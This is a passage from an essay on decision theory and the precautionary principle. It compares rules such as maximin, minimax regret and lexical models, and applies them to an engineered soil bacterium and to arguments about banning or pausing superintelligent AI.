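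Maximin can recommend absurd choices because it compares only the worst outcome of each option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the 5 has a probability of only 1%. In the bacterium's case, proof that the chance of disaster was one in a quadrillion would not change maximin's recommendation.

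The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited maximin in 2006 to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or people know them only very insecurely.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

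Gardiner thinks the resulting principle fits everyday cases such as buying insurance, and that disputes about precaution in climate policy are really about whether the conditions hold. Thalos, in *There is no core to precaution*, denies that the principle captures people's intuitions about the central cases and doubts that any single formula could.

The condition about gains is the hardest for a ban on a beneficial technology to meet. A ban on the bacterium might meet it, since $10 billion is little more than a dollar for each person on earth. A ban on the mosquito that would end malaria does not, because the minimum it guarantees includes about 600,000 deaths a year, and few people would say they care little about preventing them.

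Whether superintelligent AI meets the condition depends on which gains people have in mind. In the version of Jones's model where well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth would make a comfortable American only slightly better off. But Bostrom's patients will die without the operation, so they would not consider centuries of extra life a small gain. A moratorium meets the condition more easily than a permanent ban because most people would still get the gains later, though anyone who dies in the meantime loses everything the technology would have given them.

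The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition as requiring a possible loss so bad that no gain can outweigh it. Human extinction would then meet the condition however large the gains were. But this assumes that no gain could justify even a minute risk of extinction, and many supporters of the technology would accept such a risk to save enough lives.

The requirement that threats be realistic is less controversial. According to Hopster, who writes on climate uncertainty, everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree that far-fetched threats don't justify precaution. But if "realistic" means "probable enough", maximin needs a probability threshold after all. To avoid that, its supporters would have to judge realism another way, for instance by asking whether scientists can describe how the harm would happen.

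### Worst-case expectation

Maximin ignores the two experts' agreement that the probability is no higher than 2%. A rule that uses this information calculates the expected value of each option at every probability in the range, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Decision theorists call it Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), but "worst-case expectation" is a plainer name.

The lowest expected value of releasing the bacterium is a loss of $10 billion, at a probability of 2%. The ban's expected value never falls below zero, so the rule favours the ban. More generally, if a ban removes the danger at a known cost, worst-case expectation favours a ban whenever the top of the probability range exceeds the break-even probability. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, explains that the rule agrees with maximin when nobody can exclude any probability, and with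 ordinary expected value when the range shrinks to a single figure.

This is the rule that best supports premise 3. If the range includes every probability that nobody has ruled out, the rule forbids the release until someone shows that the probability is below a threshold. The rule also sets that threshold, so an advocate of prohibition doesn't have to choose *t* separately.

It is less obvious why a regulator should judge a release by the least favourable probability. Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two possible grounds. One is ambiguity aversion, on which people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known.

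Buchak develops the second idea in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). A cautious person might, for example, weight the better outcome by the square of its probability and give the rest of the weight to the worse one. At a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the safe outcome would have a weight of 0.995², or about 99%, and the catastrophe the remaining 1%. The break-even probability for the bacterium would therefore fall from 1% to about 0.5%.

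Buchak argues that governments should be this cautious on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk they don't know, such as future generations. Her rule still counts the benefits a ban would sacrifice. But it needs a probability to start from, and the two experts, with estimates of 0.1% and 2%, would still disagree.

### Minimax regret

Unlike worst-case expectation, minimax regret takes account of how much a ban would cost if the microbiologist were right. At 0.1%, a regulator who bans the bacterium forgoes $9 billion. At 2%, a regulator who releases it does $10 billion worse than one who bans it. The ban has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule narrowly favours it.

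*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a general result that the economist Charles Manski worked out in 2018 for a medical choice. A doctor must either keep a patient under observation or operate on a tumour that may be malignant. Surgery, like a ban, removes the danger but imposes the same burden whether or not the danger was real. The doctor knows only that the probability of cancer lies in some range, and that this range includes the break-even probability, at which surgery and observation are equally good. Minimax regret recommends surgery if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability.

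Manski's result implies that an activity should be banned when the arithmetic midpoint of its probability range exceeds the break-even probability. For the bacterium, the midpoint is 1.05%, just above the break-even 1%. A supporter of a threshold norm could therefore use the arithmetic midpoint without claiming that the two ends of the range are equally likely.

If nobody knows anything about the probability, the range runs from 0 to 100% and the midpoint is 50%. Minimax regret then favours a ban only if the break-even probability is below 50%, which means the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. The bacterium easily meets this condition. But when Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, the break-even probability is 97%, so someone who knew nothing about the probability would launch under minimax regret but not under worst-case expectation.

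Evidence that lowers the upper bound on the probability can reverse either rule's verdict. If trials show that the probability is at most 1.5%, the maximum regret from releasing the bacterium falls to $5 billion, while the maximum regret from a ban remains $9 billion. Minimax regret then permits the release, but worst-case expectation forbids it until trials show that the probability is below 1%.

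| Range that the evidence leaves open | Maximin | Worst-case expectation | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| 0.1% to 2% | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| 0.1% to 1.5% | Ban | Ban | Release |
| 0.1% to 0.9% | Ban | Release | Release |

Minimax regret also depends on the bottom of the range. If the top is 1.5%, evidence that the probability is at least 0.6% would raise the midpoint to 1.05%, and the rule would again require a ban. If the bottom is zero, the firm has to show only that the probability is below 2%, twice the break-even figure.

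### Which rule is the cautious one

Supporters of precaution disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret expresses it better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary, or fail, and in every case it will harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Under minimax regret, the lake should be treated, because the maximum regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it. Under maximin, it should be left alone, because the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it.

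Hansson considers the maximin choice the precautionary one, since precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. They add that it can support a precaution that may not work, if the expected damage without it is large enough. This matters for any ban that people might evade, because the worst case would then be to bear the burden of the ban and still suffer the catastrophe. Maximin would count against such a ban for the same reason that it counts against treating the lake.

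Minimax regret also has an odd feature, which is that adding an option the regulator will reject can change her choice between the others. When the probability ranges from 0.1% to 1.5%, the rule permits the release. Suppose a rival firm now offers a different product that works only if genes spread readily between plants, and the regulator can license at most one of the two. The rival product loses $3 billion if the true probability is 0.1% and earns $6 billion if it is 1.5%. The largest possible regrets are now $11 billion for releasing the bacterium, $12 billion for licensing the rival and $9 billion for banning both. Under minimax regret, the regulator should therefore ban both, even though she should have permitted the bacterium if the rival product had not been offered.

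This breaks the widely accepted requirement that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options disappear, since the ban is no longer acceptable once the rival product is gone. Stewart calls this requirement perhaps the most central of its kind. Dominitz and Manski are less troubled than most theorists by such failures, because they want rules that help people make better decisions in practice and don't value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. Their position is reasonable for a doctor choosing between two treatments, but less so for a government, which can usually think of a third option.

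### Possibilities nobody has listed

So far the regulator has considered two accounts of what the bacterium will do. But the bacterium might do something neither expert has thought of, and a range of probabilities for the known accounts doesn't cover that possibility.

Economists have met this difficulty when modelling past decisions. In 2005 Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent modelled the American central bank as weighing three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. Two of these theories did not yet exist in 1960, so Cogley and Sargent gave each of them a starting probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski say it would have been more accurate to treat the two theories as part of a *residual state*, a catch-all for whatever is missing from the list.

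They give every possibility, including the residual state, a number between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1, so a regulator can take unlisted possibilities more seriously without taking the listed ones less seriously. She then multiplies each regret by the number. (Dominitz and Manski do the same for expected value, but they set maximin aside because the weighted version can let possibilities with a weight of zero affect the choice.)

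The remaining problem is that nobody knows what would happen in the residual state. Dominitz and Manski address this by assuming limits on how much better or worse one option could do there than the other.

For example, suppose trials have put the probability of the known catastrophe between 0.1% and 0.9%. Every listed possibility now favours the release, by up to $9 billion. The regulator gives the residual state a weight of 0.1 and assumes that a surprise could make the release up to $50 billion worse than a ban, but never better. Her weighted regret from releasing the bacterium is at most

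0.1 × $50 billion = $5 billion,

which is less than the $9 billion she might regret forgoing, so she permits it. If she thought a surprise could cost $200 billion, the weighted regret would be $20 billion and she would ban it. The verdict changes at $90 billion, and no trial of the known dangers can tell her which side of that figure the worst surprise lies on.

Weighted expected value gives different results. If the two ends of the range are the only listed possibilities and each has a weight of 1, the release is ahead by $9 billion plus $1 billion. The regulator must ban it only if even the mildest surprise would cost at least $100 billion, and must permit it only if the worst surprise would cost no more than $100 billion. Otherwise, the method doesn't rank the two options.

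The case for precaution therefore depends on an assumption about how bad the surprises could be. Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argue that when most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone underestimates the harm from the less familiar option. This seems fair when the choice is between a new organism and ordinary fertiliser. But a ban could also have unpleasant surprises, such as a crop disease that the bacterium would have stopped.

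If the regulator can't put a bound on how bad a surprise could be, giving it any weight above zero makes her possible regret from the release unlimited. Minimax regret would then forbid every unfamiliar activity that had a safe alternative. If she can't bound the surprises under a ban either, minimax regret gives her no reason to prefer either the release or the ban. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to give the residual state any weight, so a regulator can use their method to identify what precaution requires her to assume, but not to check whether the assumption is true.

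### Putting catastrophe before everything else

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a stricter rule in 2021, which Bartha and Daniel Steel extended in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). Under this rule, an option with a lower probability of catastrophe is always better, and ordinary costs and benefits matter only when those probabilities are equal.

In this *lexical* model, every option has two scores. The first is the negative of the probability of catastrophe, and the second is ordinary expected utility, which only breaks ties. The bacterium scores between −0.001 and −0.02 on the first measure and the ban scores 0, so the ban wins however much the farmers would save, and it would still win if the bound were one in a million.

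Unlike maximin, the model can be used to choose between two options that might both end in catastrophe, because it ranks the option less likely to do so higher. Steel and Bartha also apply it to several catastrophes at once, concluding that if all are equally bad, a government should minimise the expected number. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalise it further to cases in which precaution itself might be a serious wrong, as with rules that stop men who have sex with men from giving blood.

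Few people believe that even the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe outweighs every possible benefit. Bartha and DesRoches mainly defend the model as an accurate description of how people actually reason about precaution. They and Steel also defend it as a practical tool. They argue that when probabilities and values are too uncertain for standard decision theory to settle a question, a simple model that puts avoiding catastrophe first may give better results than one that needs precise figures.

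Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, accepts that this may be true but argues that the model has a problem whenever a catastrophe is a matter of degree. He imagines a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during an epidemic. Suppose it regards 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and it decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then an expert whom hardly anyone trusts predicts 10,000. Because he might be right, the model now requires a lockdown, however great the economic loss, even though his prediction is only one patient higher.

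The government might reply that the line is vague, and that one more patient never turns a tolerable outcome into a catastrophe. But if each policy in a series adds one patient and enough money to compensate, the government will prefer each policy to the one before. It will also prefer the first policy to the last, which is plainly a catastrophe, so its preferences are circular. It could avoid this by ruling out both neighbouring policies whenever it is unclear which is better, but then it couldn't do anything. Stefánsson concludes that the model must give tiny differences extreme importance, permit circular choices, or lead to paralysis.

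Human extinction is less a matter of degree, so a defender of the lexical model could apply it only to extinction. The same problem then arises with probabilities. In 2008 some critics, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, one of the most outspoken, feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy humanity. Stefánsson thinks the courts were right to dismiss the lawsuits but that nobody could be 100% certain Rössler was wrong. Under the lexical model, that uncertainty would have been enough to stop the experiment.

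Adding a de minimis threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the perceived risk is just below the threshold, one more dissenting professor might raise it above, and the experiment would have to stop whatever its benefits. A vague threshold leads back to circular reasoning or paralysis.

A threshold set at the break-even probability is also a sharp line, but it doesn't have this fault. Releasing the bacterium has an expected gain of $100 million at a probability of 0.99% and an expected loss of $100 million at 1.01%. A regulator who is just on the wrong side of the line therefore makes a small mistake, whereas in the lexical model a tiny change in probability can lead her to forgo a benefit of any size.

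### Peterson's impossibility results

The lexical model was partly a response to an older, more general objection. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson claimed that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He supported this with two theorems, each showing that a precautionary rule conflicts with other requirements of rational choice.

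The rule in the simpler theorem ranks options only by their total probability of catastrophe, and a lower total is better. Suppose two products could each destroy either the world's wheat or all its cereals. The first has a 2% chance of destroying only the wheat and a 1% chance of destroying all cereals, and the second has those chances reversed. Both have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so the rule ranks them equally. But the first is clearly better, because it is less likely to cause the worse disaster.

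The other theorem concerns a more careful rule. It rejects an option that is *sufficiently* more likely to cause a catastrophe than the alternative, provided that the two catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. Peterson showed that this rule conflicts with three requirements taken together:

- A person can rank all the options consistently.
- An option is never worse than another if it does at least as well whatever happens.
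- If ordinary prospects get worse, some non-negligible fall in the probability of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.

The last of these, which Peterson calls an Archimedean condition, is the one that critics dispute. An invented case shows why it causes trouble. A government can choose between two programmes for fighting a famine:

| | Famine ends | Nothing changes | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
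| Cautious programme | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| Bold programme | 90% | 8% | 2% |

If a 2% risk is sufficiently greater than a 1% risk, the precautionary rule forbids the bold programme, however many people the famine is killing. Anyone who thinks the extra chance of ending the famine could justify the extra risk has to reject the rule.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Stewart's reply

Boyer-Kassem does not find this conflict surprising. People who hold that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit could compensate for them already deny the Archimedean condition, so a theorem that assumes it can't show that their view is incoherent. He adds that nobody should assume in general that all outcomes can be compared, for example an economic gain in one place with a loss of human lives in another.

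He also objects that Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes. Other writers think precaution matters most when no one can make such a list. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons, for example, nobody foresaw the damage to the ozone layer.

His remaining objection is that Peterson's rule can lead to the more dangerous option. In his example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant has two possible methods. To put numbers on his example, suppose the first method kills the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10%, while the second kills it in five separate scenarios with a probability of 4% each. Under Peterson's rule, the team would compare only the most likely fatal scenario for each method and choose the second. But the second method's total risk is 20%, so no sensible supporter of precaution would choose it.

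Stewart's 2025 generalisation answers some of these objections. Stewart assumes only that, from any set of options, a person can pick out at least one that is acceptable. The person need not be able to rank all the options, compare all their values or say which of any two events is more likely. Stewart also drops Peterson's requirements about consistent ranking and dominance. His version of the rule adds up all the ways an option could lead to its one catastrophic outcome, so it chooses correctly in the nuclear plant case.

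He also weakens the Archimedean condition until it is very hard to deny. It now requires only that, in at least one pair of options like the two famine programmes, with the same possible outcomes and no negligible probabilities, the sufficiently more dangerous option is acceptable. The two options needn't be equally good, or even comparable. This also answers Steel's objection that any claim about exactly how much extra benefit offsets a given increase in danger would be arbitrary.

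The rule then contradicts the condition, because the rule forbids all such choices and the condition permits one. In that sense Boyer-Kassem was right that the conflict is direct, but Stewart shows that appealing to deep uncertainty or incomparable values doesn't remove it. A defender of the rule has to say that no improvement in ordinary prospects could ever justify a sufficiently greater, non-negligible risk of catastrophe. Stewart doesn't fully answer the point about missing outcomes, replying only that precaution has no interesting application unless people can describe the possible outcomes at least roughly.

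### Which versions escape

Peterson claimed to have refuted every version of the precautionary principle, but the theorems apply only to some. The simpler one applies to rules that treat all options with the same total probability of catastrophe as equally good. Stewart concedes that supporters of precaution might drop this requirement, and the lexical model does, using ordinary costs and benefits to break ties. The lexical model also avoids the other theorem because it never allows a greater risk of catastrophe in return for benefits, but this exposes it to the trilemma.

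Maximin avoids this problem only by ignoring the difference between 1% and 2%. It permits both famine programmes because they have the same worst outcome. Worst-case expectation and minimax regret avoid the problem because they let a large enough benefit justify the bold programme.

Stewart suggests another way to combine precaution with trade-offs. A decision-maker first keeps only the options that are best at some probability in the range, then chooses among them by worst-case expectation. With a range of 0.1% to 2%, both releasing the bacterium and banning it survive the first step, since each is best at one end, and the second step selects the ban. If the upper end falls to 0.9%, a ban is not best at any probability in the range, so only the release remains. Worst-case expectation alone gives the same verdicts in both cases, but the first step guarantees that a ban is never chosen unless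 it is best at some probability in the range.

Stewart's theorem doesn't count against premise 3 either, at least for the bacterium. Stewart's version of the rule compares two options that both carry a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, and here the ban carries no such risk. Even when both options are dangerous, premise 3 doesn't require anyone to choose the safer one. With *t* at 5%, a government that can prove the figures for the famine programmes may choose either. With *t* at 0.5%, both fail, and premise 3 would forbid both. If the government decided that it had to use one anyway, and always chose the less dangerous one, it would be following the rule that Stewart's theorem counts against.

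Rules that ignore catastrophic risks below a fixed floor avoid circular preferences, but they can permit each chemical on a list when it is considered alone and still reject all of them together. Stefánsson describes this as a breach of Sub-alternative Dominance, the principle that if one option is better than another in each separate respect, it should be better overall. He thinks a defender of precaution might accept this breach, and he notes that his theorems don't apply when people can't say which of two outcomes is more likely.

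## The case against the precautionary principle

Cass Sunstein argues that regulations create risks too, so a rule that forbids every unproven risk also forbids those regulations. His objection is simpler than Peterson's and doesn't depend on formal requirements of rational choice.

### Paralysis

*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) criticises a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein's main objection is that this version gives no guidance, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction."

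His most detailed example is arsenic in drinking water. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, American officials had to decide whether to tighten the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives annually.

A cautious regulator would seem to have to choose the stricter limit. But poorer people tend to be less healthy, so an expensive rule may itself cost lives. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. At the lowest figure, the new limit would cause

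$200 million / $7 million ≈ 29 deaths a year.

The other two estimates are about 13 deaths and 4. If the limit saves only six people, it causes more deaths than it prevents on two of the three estimates. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of the estimates, but a principle that applies to possible risks must also apply to the risk that the limit causes deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher costs would drive people to private wells, which have high levels of contamination.

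Regulation can also do harm by keeping something useful off the market. Long drug trials, for example, protect patients from bad drugs but also deprive other patients of good ones.

None of this counts against premise 3, which concerns only catastrophes. A society can recover from 29 deaths a year, so premise 3 neither requires nor forbids the stricter arsenic limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply from Alan Randall, who says Sunstein is attacking a straw man because most formulations of the principle mention severe dangers. Randall's charge is only partly fair. Sunstein requires a threat to have some minimal scientific plausibility, but he deliberately doesn't require the damage to be serious or irreversible.

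The objection does apply to premise 3 when a ban might itself cause a catastrophe. Sunstein observes that a country without nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which adds to global warming. Anyone who thinks that both reactors and warming might cause a catastrophe, and that nobody can bound either risk, would have to prohibit reactors and also prohibit banning them.

### Steel's consistency requirement

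Steel points out that even with a threshold, the contradiction remains whenever the harm from the precaution meets the same standard of evidence as the harm it was meant to prevent.

Steel also rejects two popular replies to this objection. Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is then taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs also promote resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a serious side effect just because it lies outside the chosen context. Other writers say that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which would make a dangerous technology worse than a missed benefit. But a government that passes a regulation is also acting, so on this view any harm the regulation causes should count just as heavily.

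Steel's own answer is to require *consistency*, meaning that a version of the principle can justify a precaution only if the same version doesn't also forbid it. Among the precautions that pass, governments should prefer the cheapest, a requirement he calls *efficiency*. The two requirements together are what he means by proportionality.

Suppose a blight is attacking the world's cereals, and the engineered soil bacterium happens to protect against it. The figures below are invented.

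| Option | Chance of losing the world's cereals | Rule with a 1% threshold | Rule with a 2.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3% | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Permanent ban | 2% | Forbidden | Permitted |
| One-season moratorium with sealed trials | 0.5% | Permitted | Permitted |

With a threshold of 1%, the principle can justify the moratorium but not a permanent ban. At 2.5% it can justify either, and the cheaper one is preferred because it is more efficient. Any threshold that forbids the ban also forbids the release, so the requirement can't be used to favour the more dangerous option.

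This answers the charge of contradiction, but it can still require comparing the two risks, as Sunstein recommends. If the only options were release and a permanent ban, a supporter of Steel's view would have to compare the risks to find a threshold between 2% and 3%. If all anyone could say was that each risk lay somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, no threshold would separate them and the principle would give no recommendation. Threshold versions can therefore lead to paralysis too, but only when the precaution is about as dangerous as the activity. Whether a ban on superintelligence is that dangerous is a separate, factual dispute.

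The harms of needless precaution and of inaction are often plainly unequal. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that if governments take precautions against climate change that turn out to be unnecessary, they waste money, but if they take none and the worst happens, survival on earth may become very difficult or impossible.

### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that the strong principle forbids everything, and that many people think it tells them what to do because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook what it might provide. They also tend to think of nature as benign, and they fear dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, more than less memorable ones, such as heat waves.

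Cass Sunstein emphasizes *probability neglect*, people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. During the Washington sniper attacks of October 2002, residents took far more precautions than the statistics warranted. Some of these precautions involved extra driving, which probably increased their risk.

A threshold norm helps correct this bias, because anyone who applies it must state a probability. Premise 3 does less to correct it, because a frightened public can keep asking for proof of safety without considering how likely the harm is.

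But bias can also make people too relaxed. Sunstein himself mentions short-sighted officials and unrealistic optimism, and he accepts that precaution can be a useful corrective in some settings. It is hard to say whether bias makes people overestimate or underestimate the risk of human extinction. Nobody remembers an extinction, so the danger should be easy to ignore, yet films have made robot uprisings easy to imagine. And the fact that a bias draws people to a principle doesn't show that the principle is wrong.

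### What Sunstein accepts

Sunstein supports some forms of precaution, though he is sometimes read as opposing all of them. In *The Paralyzing Principle* he calls the weak versions of the principle "unobjectionable and important" and says it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster. He wants a principle that calls for paying careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and also for weighing the risks of preventing them.

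Cass Sunstein, a critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle, proposes narrower ones in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2005). He argues that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst case is catastrophic, he favours special precautions even if nobody can give a reliable probability.

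Those principles could support a moratorium on superintelligence, since a moratorium gives up some benefits now to keep an option open. But unlike premise 3, they don't make the lack of a bound on the risk enough to justify a ban. A regulator would still have to ask what would be lost under the moratorium and what new dangers it would create.

Critics sometimes add that the weak versions are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel disagrees, reading them as a rule against any method of government decision-making that leads to inaction whenever the science is uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis would break that rule if officials refused to act until they had probabilities that nobody could supply. The history of regulation seems to support him, since companies and governments have often treated the lack of proof as a reason to wait.

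### Manson's wager

In 2002 Neil Manson compared one kind of precautionary argument with Pascal's wager. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a ban, an opponent can describe a possible catastrophe that the ban would cause, and the two possibilities cancel out. Pascal's critics argue the same way when they imagine a god who punishes believers and rewards doubters.

In the case of the soil bacterium, someone could argue that a ban might cause a fertiliser shortage, which might lead to a border dispute and then to nuclear war. This is far-fetched, but nobody can rule it out.

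Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, makes a similar argument in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026). He suggests taking the argument that AI might destroy humanity and replacing "destroy" with "save". An AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine against it, and advanced AI might protect people from asteroids or runaway climate change. Unlike Manson, who thinks the two possibilities are evenly matched, Kaplan thinks rescue is much more plausible. He therefore needs evidence about their relative likelihood, but most of what he offers is about the benefits of present systems.

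One reply to Manson is that two possibilities cancel only if they are equally likely and equally bad, and having no evidence about either doesn't show that they are. A more practical reply is to ignore threats that aren't credible. In David Resnik's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a threat is credible only if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent, an analogy or a good fit with what scientists already know. A threat can pass this test and still be extremely unlikely. The danger that the bacterium's gene will spread passes this test because biologists have seen genes move from crops into wild relatives. The nuclear war fails it because nobody has any evidence connecting it to this fertiliser.

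Manson's objection therefore defeats any rule that requires action on a bare possibility, including premise 3 if "might" means only that nobody can rule the catastrophe out. It doesn't defeat a rule that applies only when the credence is at least 1%, because nobody thinks the fertiliser war is anywhere near that likely.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a related worry about tiny probabilities of enormous disasters, known as Pascal's mugging, is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but critics also deny that these claims have any basis.

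### Numbers without grounds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this criticism in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past events, as car insurers do, or calculate it from a theory. No past event closely resembles extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about losing control of a superintelligent system. Astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from theory because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts changes with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

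When no one can bound a risk, estimates of it rest on personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but few changed their minds. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong record in general forecasting. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

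Track records can't show whose probability estimates are right for very unlikely disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. To be 95% confident that the better forecaster would score higher, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor are happy to forecast, but checking estimates of very unlikely disasters would take far too many forecasts.

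They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities that discuss it. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

This is a persuasive argument against precise figures, and it weakens expected-value calculations and any threshold norm that depends on a single credence. But premise 2 is only that nobody can show the probability is below *t*, which is true if every estimate is a guess. Someone who wants proof of safety first can accept almost everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting and still favour a ban.

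When nobody can bound a risk, a low estimate of it is also a guess. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for moving from "nobody can predict this" to "so it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth, they would have no past cases to go on, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. Alexander also says a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His point about safety doesn't depend on this claim, which is harder to defend because the aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, and these can't all have a probability of 50%.

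Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, though they don't claim that AI is safe. Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that the uncertainty applies to their claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy raises it.

Their best answer is the political argument that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever proposes a restriction has to justify the numbers behind it. This gives a reason to treat the two sides differently, but like premise 3, it is a principle about the burden of proof, and it doesn't follow from the weakness of the forecasts. It is also less compelling when the activity endangers people who never agreed to it. Those people could say just as fairly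 that nobody should expose them to a risk of death because of a controversial belief that AI is safe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that rough numbers are also normal in risk management. Engineers judged the risk to the space shuttle *Challenger* without large statistical trials, and risk managers routinely use imprecise, contested probabilities that they have to extract from experts' qualitative judgements.

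### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments build resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks would all help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or a superintelligence. They prefer these measures to restricting who can build powerful systems, because a single leak or a cheaper training method could make such limits ineffective.

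The case against precaution is strong for misuse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them too, and they became a standard part of computer security. The essay applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, where laboratories can screen orders for synthetic DNA no matter who designed the sequence. It accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but calls for a stronger justification when it restricts companies that aren't themselves causing the harm.

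Resilience is less help against a catastrophe, since society can't recover from one, though measures that make the catastrophe less likely are still useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be false, but some of their own proposals fail this test. They recommend cautiously promoting open models and wide access to AI, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say governments should be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. The measures that would help in every case make a good minimum programme, but people who disagree about superintelligence will still disagree about the rest.

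### Freedom to innovate

Other critics start from the value of new technology. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the *proactionary principle* as a rival to precaution. He argued that people's freedom to innovate is vital to humanity, that governments should count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and that whoever wants the restriction should bear the burden of proof. Because More also wanted measures to be proportionate to the probability and size of a harm, his principle could support a ban on something shown to be very dangerous. It conflicts with premise 3 over what to do when nobody can show whether something is dangerous.

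The main practical argument against the precautionary principle is that inventors learn by trial and error. Many inventions that made life safer exist only because somebody took a risk.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reasoned similarly in a late 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball thinks governments should mostly let people use a technology, deal with harms through the courts, and write standards once they have experience. He fears that an approval regime would let unions and established companies block useful systems because they threaten jobs. He also thinks such regimes preserve outdated assumptions. American drug regulators, for instance, test medicines on large populations, although many diseases may need treatments tailored to the individual.

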